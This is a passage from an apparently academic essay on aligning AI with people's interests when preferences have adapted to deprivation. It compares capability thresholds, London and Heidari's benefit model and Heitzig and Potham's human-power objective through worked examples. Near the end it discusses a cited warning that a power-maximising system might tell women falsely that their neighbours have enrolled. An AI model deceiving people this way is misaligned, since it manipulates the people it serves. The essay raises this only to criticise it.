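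An earlier draft, Pattison (2025), *The Non-Ideal Turn in AI Alignment*, sets out two objections to starting with an ideal. First, getting closer to the ideal can make things worse. Suppose a perfect town would offer women both training and free childcare. Opening a training course without childcare seems to bring the town closer to that ideal, but women who enrol might lose income and then have to drop out. Second, if we can break the ideal down into separate principles, each with its own value, we can use those principles without the ideal. We don't need a theory of the perfect town to see that a course that admits women is better than one that excludes them.

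This is the best defence of preference-based training, and it answers the claim that developers must solve ethics before they can improve a chatbot. But that claim isn't part of the objection from adaptive preferences. Sen, whom Pattison names among the thinkers who popularised non-ideal theory, also compares real situations without describing a perfect one, but he doesn't judge them by how satisfied people are.

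Pattison's defence can answer the objection only if the comparisons include options people have lost. If raters choose between advising Asha to find more customers and advising her to raise her prices, they can improve the advice for years without ever seeing an answer that mentions the course. Someone has to show them that answer, and some raters should be women who have tried both sewing and training.

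The defence also needs a way to find harms that people don't report. According to Pattison's abstract, non-ideal methods target "manifest harms", but a harm can become less visible when people adapt to it and stop complaining. A developer could look for other evidence, such as whether women who hear about the course enrol, what they earn afterwards and why some leave. If few enrol, the developer must still judge whether the town owes them anything more, such as an earlier bus. That judgement requires a view about what the women should be able to do, though not a blueprint for a perfect society.

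## Capability thresholds and human power as replacement standards

Sen and Nussbaum's capability approach is the best-developed account of what people should be able to do, and several researchers have turned it into a standard for AI. Someone who applies it to Asha looks first at the lives she could lead, and only then at which of them she wants.

### From resources to real freedom

People need resources to live well, but they differ in what they can do with them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* calls the personal, social and environmental conditions behind these differences "conversion factors". A free place on the course is more useful to a woman who can read and lives near the bus route than to one who can't read and lives far from it. The right to enrol is therefore only part of the capability to get trained.

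London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, built these ideas into a model of when an AI system benefits somebody. They adapt Sen's notation:

$$b=f(x;\,s,c)$$

*x* stands for a person's resources, including money, equipment and information such as which jobs are open. Her own characteristics, such as physical strength and literacy, are *c*, and the relevant features of her society, such as its roads and social norms, are *s*. The function *f* is the way she uses what she has, and *b* lists everything she does and is as a result, so each *b* describes one life she might lead. In London and Heidari's example, an older woman can read library books only if she knows the language and can get to a library, and if no social norm keeps her out.

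For years the obstacle to Asha's training was in *s*. The course refused women, so more money or better reading skills wouldn't have got her onto it. An AI adviser mostly works on *x* and *c*, by giving people information and teaching them skills, so it may be the wrong tool when the problem is a rule. London and Heidari say the choice between adding resources, developing the person's abilities and reforming the society is always an ethical one.

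All the lives a person could reach make up her freedom, *Q*. Some of them may be lives that nobody should have to lead, so London and Heidari also define her *real* freedom:

$$Q^*=\{\,b\in Q:\ r(b)\succeq\theta\,\}$$

The function *r* rates a life on each basic capability, and θ gives the minimum for each. The list of capabilities comes from Nussbaum, who names ten: life; bodily health; bodily integrity; senses, imagination and thought; emotions; practical reason; affiliation; relations with other species; play; and control over one's environment. A life belongs to $Q^*$ only if it reaches all ten minimums, so excellent health can't make up for a lack of bodily integrity. Everyone is entitled to at least one such life.

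The minimums don't depend on what a society expects or can afford, so a town can't lower θ by adapting to less. London and Heidari let θ vary with *c*, since some disabilities make certain minimums impossible to reach. But *c* also includes acquired skills, so anyone using the formula would have to make sure it doesn't lower the minimum for a woman who was never taught to read.

### Meaningful benefit and Asha's two options

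People who are above every minimum still want different things. London and Heidari write *v* for a person's considered, well-informed values, which may rate a life on several goals separately, such as career and family. They distinguish *v* from everyday preferences, which may be trivial or impulsive. One life beats another if it is at least as good for every goal and better for one, and the *maximal* life plans are those that no available life beats:

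$$M(Q,v)=\{\,b\in Q:\ \text{no } b'\in Q \text{ has } v(b')\succ v(b)\,\}$$

An AI system interacts with a person, in their sense, whenever it changes her resources, her characteristics or her society. They give two necessary conditions for this to be permissible:

1. If $Q^*$ had any lives in it before, it must still have some afterwards.
2. For every life in *M*, the person must still have one that is at least as good by her own values.

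London and Heidari also separate weak benefits from meaningful ones. A smart speaker that saves people from reaching for their phones to play music is a weak benefit to most of them, because it expands their options without making their lives go better. A meaningful benefit must improve either $Q^*$, judged by the basic capabilities, or *M*, judged by the person's considered values. Once someone can reach every minimum, they generally judge further changes by *M*.

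Suppose piecework and the course both meet every minimum, and Asha's considered values match the scores we gave her at the start. She now gives piecework 6 and the course 4, but she would give piecework 4 and the course 8 if the course had always been open to her.

| | By her present values | By the values she would have had |
|---|---|---|
| Maximal life plan when she has both options | Piecework | Course |
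| A system opens the course to her | No meaningful benefit | Meaningful benefit |
| A system closes it to her again | Permissible under both conditions | Violates the second condition |

If we judge by Asha's present values, a system could shut her out of the course without wronging her, because she would keep the life she rates higher. London and Heidari say in a footnote that they treat *v* as fixed and leave changes in values to later work. This simplification is reasonable for a model of a single interaction, but the life-plan half of their standard then reflects whatever adaptation has done to her values. Requiring those values to be well informed helps only as much as requiring informed preferences did.

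A different problem arises when each life is rated on two goals, because the verdict on an option can then depend on whether the person already has it. Suppose Asha rates piecework 4 for career and 8 for family, and the course 7 and 5. Neither beats the other, so both belong to *M* once she has both. Closing the course would then wrong her by violating the second condition, since no remaining option matches its 7 for career. But opening it wouldn't have counted as a meaningful benefit, because the formal definition requires a new life that beats an old one. London and Heidari's verbal explanation is broader and includes any new way of pursuing the person's plans.

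Like the Pareto criterion, the second condition protects the contractor's $900 a week if his plans depend on it. London and Heidari acknowledge that they haven't addressed how to rank different people's claims.

We must also choose where in the model to record adaptation, such as Asha's feeling that classrooms are for other people. If we treat that feeling as a value, it belongs in *v*, and she is free to take the course but would rather not. If we treat it as an obstacle, like being unable to read, it belongs in *c*, and the course isn't really among her options even though it accepts women. In the second case, a free trial day might expand her freedom. A developer can't determine from the formula which case applies to Asha.

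### People who start below a threshold

The minimums can better account for Asha's case if we read them more demandingly. London and Heidari follow Nussbaum in holding that affiliation includes being treated as other people's moral equal, and they extend this to fair economic dealings. On that reading, every life Asha could lead while the course excluded women fell below the minimum, however well her sewing paid, so her $Q^*$ was empty until the rule changed. Admitting her was therefore a great benefit, regardless of what she had come to want.

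This is the verdict a critic of adaptive preferences would hope for, and London and Heidari clearly intend it. They write that the most significant benefits are those that lift someone over a minimum she couldn't reach before. But their formal definition of this kind of benefit, Definition 4, rules it out. If $Q^{*\prime}$ is the person's real freedom after the interaction, part of the definition is

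$$\exists\, b\in Q^*\ \ \exists\, b'\in Q^{*\prime}:\quad r(b')\succ_\theta r(b)$$

So some life she has afterwards must be better than some life that was in $Q^*$ before. If $Q^*$ was empty, there was no such life, and the requirement fails even if her new life is excellent. A person who can't reach one of the ten minimums always has an empty $Q^*$, because every life in it must reach all ten. Definition 4 therefore can't be met for anyone below a minimum, and for people who reach all ten, London and Heidari mostly use *M* instead. A footnote considers people who start with an empty $Q^*$, but says only that an interaction must not make things worse for them.

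They could still qualify through *M*, if the change serves their own values. But someone who is deprived and has adapted even in her considered values, the case that worried Sen, then has no way to qualify. If she sees no point in learning to read, giving her the chance does not count as a meaningful benefit under the model as written.

The mistake is in the formula rather than the idea, and we can repair it by measuring how far below the minimums a person is. For each life she could lead, add up the amounts by which it falls short, and take the smallest total:

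$$D(Q)=\min_{b\in Q}\ \sum_{k=1}^{10}\max\bigl(0,\ \theta_k-r_k(b)\bigr)$$

*D* is zero exactly when $Q^*$ contains at least one life. We can then say that a system meaningfully benefits someone below a minimum if it reduces *D*.

Suppose Lata lives in a village outside Asha's town. The minimum is 5 for both health and literacy, and she already meets the other minimums. Each arrangement below makes only one life possible for her.

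| | Health | Literacy | Shortfall *D* | Benefit under Definition 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 3 | 2 | 5 | |
| AI reading tutor | 3 | 5 | 2 | No |
| Tutor and a visiting nurse | 5 | 5 | 0 | No |
| Tutor paid for by closing the clinic | 1 | 5 | 4 | No |

The repair gives credit for the tutor even though Lata remains below the minimum for health, and more credit when a nurse comes too. Its weakness shows in the last row, where *D* falls from 5 to 4 although Lata's health has got worse, because the sum lets a gain in literacy offset a loss in health. Nussbaum treats each capability as a separate entitlement, so we should also require that no single shortfall grows.

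Even then, someone has to assign numbers to health and literacy, which the original yes-or-no test mostly avoids. But *D* doesn't include Lata's own values, so her adaptation can't make the tutor worthless, and she can still decide whether to use it.

### Assistants that maximise a person's options

Heitzig and Potham prefer not to use a list, because they think it would be hard to compile and an AI system would need a deep understanding of meaning to apply it. They want AI systems to increase people's power to attain whatever goals they might have.

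The idea grew out of a measure that Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv called empowerment in 2005. Empowerment is how much information a person's actions could carry about what happens next. It is zero if all her actions lead to the same result, and $\log_2 k$ bits if she can bring about any of *k* results for certain. Later researchers used approximations of empowerment to train assistants, which can then help without knowing what the user wants. For instance, unlocking a door usually gives someone more options whether or not they plan to go through it.

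Helping one person can reduce another person's options. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) simulated an assistant that served one user on a small grid shared with a bystander. They compared the bystander's empowerment with what it would have been if the assistant had moved at random. Depending on what the assistant could do, training it to maximise the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander in 27% to 56% of the layouts. When the assistant instead inferred the user's goal and helped with it, the range was 49% to 96%. The highest rates came from assistants that could freeze the bystander in place.

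In some layouts the bystander started out trapped in a corner behind a box. The assistant learned to leave the box there because moving it never helped the user. If the contractor can afford a good assistant and Asha can't, she may be in the same position. Yang and colleagues also tried adding the two people's empowerment together. This improved the bystander's position in 52% of the 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander. It made no significant difference in the rest, and the user reached fewer goals.

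### An objective for many people's power

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, designed an objective for systems that affect many people. The system doesn't try to find out what anybody's goals are. It considers a wide range of possible goals, and for each goal *g* it estimates the probability *V*(*g*) that a person would attain it if she had it. Her power, in bits, is

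$$W=\log_2\sum_g V(g)^2$$

Squaring the probabilities favours options people can rely on. Someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has one bit of power. Someone who can only choose between two coin tosses, with four possible outcomes in all, has $\log_2(4\times\tfrac14)=0$ bits.

Suppose the only goals are a life of piecework and a life with training. While the course excluded her, Asha could attain only the first, so she had zero bits of power. Now that she can attain either for certain, she has one bit. Neither her dislike of the course nor the cause of that dislike affects this measure.

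To combine people's power, Heitzig and Potham use a formula that gives most weight to those with least. Without a further adjustment for changes over time, it is

$$U=-\sum_h 2^{-\xi W_h}$$

where the sum runs over people and ξ sets the aversion to inequality. They choose ξ = 1. If the contractor can attain eight goals for certain and Asha only one, *U* is −(1/8 + 1), or −1.125. Opening the course to her raises it to −0.625. Giving the contractor a million goals instead would raise it only to about −1, so the system has a strong reason to open the course.

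The formula also does not depend on who had what first. If money translates steadily into power, a system dividing $1,000 between Asha and the contractor will choose $500 each, whatever they earned last week. That removes the starting-point baseline more thoroughly than London and Heidari's conditions do, but it would alarm anyone who thinks, like Nozick, that how people got their money matters. The long-term version does account for what people could do later, so a system using it would still count the harm if a sudden change ruined somebody.

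Heitzig and Potham chose ξ = 1 to protect a person's last choice between two things. Taking it from Asha can't then be justified by any gain to one other person who already has such a choice. It can be justified by gains to two. If Asha and two neighbours can each attain two goals, *U* is −1.5. If she loses one of hers while each neighbour goes from two to five, *U* rises to −1.4. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, prove the general rule: to protect one person's last choice against any gains to *k* others who start with one bit each, it is enough that

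$$2^{\xi}\ge k+1$$

For a thousand neighbours, ξ has to be about 10. In setting ξ, the developer makes a moral judgment about how many people's gains should outweigh one woman's last choice. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge this and call such numbers normative parameters.

They tested the earlier version of the objective in a simple simulation with one human behind a locked door. The robot didn't know where the human wanted to go. In all five training runs it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and get out of the way. We would want the same from a system that found the course closed to Asha, but nobody in the simulation wanted the door to stay locked.

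### Where the values are hidden

A system that counts goals needs a rule for when two goals are different. Suppose its model of Asha's world treats sewing with each of ten colours of thread as a separate goal. Adding the course takes her from ten goals to eleven, a gain of about 0.14 bits, while adding ten more colours gains her a full bit. To get the intended answer, the developer has to decide that being trained matters more than sewing with another colour, which is the kind of judgement Nussbaum states openly in her list.

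Heitzig and Potham recognise that the goals or their level of detail could be chosen badly, and call for independent testing. They hope to derive the goals from what language models have learned about people in general, which avoids collecting data on each individual. But if few women in the training text sought technical training, the model may not include it as a goal for Asha. The 2026 paper requires every state of the world to satisfy at least one possible goal. A broad goal such as "Asha has an income" would meet that requirement without distinguishing piecework from the course.

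Adaptation can also affect the measure through the system's model of behaviour, which has to predict what a woman who wanted training would do. If the system learns from the town's records that she would enrol only one time in ten, opening the course gives Asha $\log_2(1+0.1^2)$, or about 0.014 bits, instead of one bit. But the system would also get credit for raising that probability, perhaps by helping her with the application.

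The same model affects how many options the system offers. People make mistakes when they face long menus, so the system limits the number of options. Under Heitzig and Potham's formula, it would offer about six to someone whose reliability β is 2, but only about two to someone whose β is 1. If the model underestimated the reliability of the women in Asha's town, the system would offer them fewer options, supposedly to protect them from mistakes.

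The formula also counts goals the same way whatever their content, so the contractor's ability to keep women off the course adds to his power. The women's loss will usually outweigh his gain, because they have less power to begin with, but the formula doesn't treat his goal as illegitimate. London and Heidari can at least say that excluding the women denies them something they are entitled to.

The 2026 paper warns that a system might spread false beliefs about how other people will behave if that increased everyone's power. Such a lie could be tempting in Asha's town. If each woman is waiting for the others to enrol, a system could tell all of them that their neighbours already have, and they might then enrol, making the claim true. London and Heidari would class this as deception if it steered a woman away from a life she valued more. An honest alternative is to put the interested women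 in touch with each other.

Heitzig and Potham also suggest a compromise, in which the system gradually learns what people want and gives those goals more weight. Such a system would be more useful day to day, but the more it learned about Asha's present goals, the less credit it would get for keeping the course open to her.

### Flourishing Value Theory and human development

Flourishing Value Theory, Ruan's proposed measure of AI's economic value, also sets minimums and covers much more than individual options. Evaluators report how an AI system affects people's physical, emotional, financial, relational and spiritual well-being, as well as the condition of the planet. They may combine these effects into a score to compare alternatives, but a high score can't make up for falling below a minimum. The minimums include basic health and security, freedom from manipulation, and protection for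 minorities who would otherwise bear severe harm for everyone else's benefit.

Ruan lets evaluators compare a system either with a credible future without it or with the best alternative. The app that finds Asha better-paid sewing orders could pass the first comparison and fail the second, because the same money might have paid for an earlier bus to the course. A critic of the status quo should insist on the second comparison.

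Ruan and Teubner (2026), in *Optimising for Flourishing*, propose a companion measure, Return on Flourishing, which relates the gain in flourishing to the resources used, the risks taken and the opportunities forgone. Efficiency matters when money is short, but people with poor conversion factors need more resources to reach the same level of flourishing. If teaching a woman to read costs $100 in Asha's town and $500 in Lata's village, an investor who ranks projects by their return will leave the village until last. The floors would have to override the ranking, and Ruan hasn't yet put the theory into formulas that show when they would.

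Flourishing is attractive as a standard partly because preferences change so much. *Positive Alignment* (2026) cites this instability as one reason why aligning AI with preferences alone is inadequate. That is a good reason in general, but it doesn't apply to the hardest cases of adaptation, because preferences like Jayamma's can stay stable for decades.

The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) has worked with the capability approach for decades. Its Human Development Index, which the approach inspired, ranks countries by life expectancy, schooling and income, and doesn't measure satisfaction. UNDP's *Human Development Report 2025* (2025), which is about AI, argues that attention to what the technology can do has obscured the choices people have and can realise. According to UNDP, the aim of development is for people to live lives that they "value and have reasons to value". Asha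 values piecework, and may also have reasons to value training. UNDP's phrase covers both, but it doesn't settle which should guide an assistant when they conflict.

IISD's summary, *Human Development Report 2025 Shows AI's Potential to Reignite Development*, lists the areas where UNDP wants action: an economy where people work with AI instead of competing against it, human agency at every stage from design to deployment, and modern education and health systems. These are policies for governments more than tests for a product, but they draw attention to *s*, the part of Asha's situation that a personal assistant is least able to change.

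### Who writes the list

Nussbaum wrote her list of capabilities as a philosopher, though she revised it after talking with women in India. A developer who adopted it would apply her judgement to millions of people. London and Heidari answer that the list requires less agreement than it seems to. They argue that people who disagree about what makes a life good still share an interest in being able to form, pursue and revise a plan of their own, and that anyone needs the basic capabilities to do this.

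Some people will reject even the capability to revise one's plans. Hill's Deferential Wife may have no wish to revise hers, and a community built on obedience may see doing so as a vice. Defenders of the list can reply that the capability places little burden on her. She can go on deferring, while her daughter, who may want something else, can choose differently. The reply is strong, but accepting it means siding with the daughter against a community that would prefer she not have that choice.

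Bondi, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Envisioning Communities*, want the people an AI project affects to decide which capabilities it should serve. They criticise developers who count any net improvement over the status quo as social good, because a project can achieve one while distributing its effects unfairly or ignoring people's rights. They add that people might have had different preferences in better circumstances. A project can then be counted as progress while contributing to "the entrenchment of existing inequality".

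Their last point also counts against their remedy. If the women of Asha's town lost interest in training while the course excluded them, they may not mention it when the workshop's organisers ask which capabilities they care about. The organisers would then have replaced Asha's adapted preference with one shared across her town.

The workshop can reduce the problem and still leave the decision to residents by starting with a broad list and asking for reasons to remove items. Training then stays on the list if nobody mentions it. Providing a capability that few people turn out to want wastes some money, but leaving out one that many would have come to want is a worse mistake, because they may never discover it. This favours a longer list, within the limits of the budget.

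The organisers should also invite women from towns where the course has been open for years, and they can ask residents what stands in the way of training. A woman who sees no point in training may still know better than an expert that the bus comes too late, or that nobody will mind her children. Adaptation affects her wants much more than her knowledge of these obstacles, so the residents can shape *s* and *c* in the developer's model even while people argue about θ.

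Critics also fear that a list will be used to justify paternalism. A minimum for health, for example, could become an excuse to police people's diets. London and Heidari accept that some people could live above a minimum and choose not to, such as someone who works very long hours because the work fulfils them. They think respect generally rules out forcing such people to change.

They permit interference only in narrow circumstances. In their example, a man absorbed in conversation steps onto the wrong train, and his friend pulls him off. The friend knows which train he wants, the man doesn't know a crucial fact, there is no time to tell him, and pulling him off does less harm than letting him go. An adviser could rarely justify acting against Asha's wishes on these grounds, since it nearly always has time to tell her about the course. If she still prefers to sew after hearing the facts,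 she isn't acting out of ignorance as the man was.

Measurement may be the hardest problem. A developer can observe that Lata doesn't read but can't directly observe whether she could have learned. Two women may lead the same life even though only one of them had a choice. Experts also have to decide what level of literacy is enough, and a small change in that minimum could reclassify thousands of people. *D* makes the exact cutoff matter less, because someone just below it counts as slightly deprived, not as deprived as Lata. London and Heidari warn against automating their criteria and offer the model as a shared vocabulary for ethicists and engineers.

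But a developer can detect an exclusion without a complete measure of capability. It could have women apply for the course and record how many get a place, how long the journey takes and what they pay for childcare.
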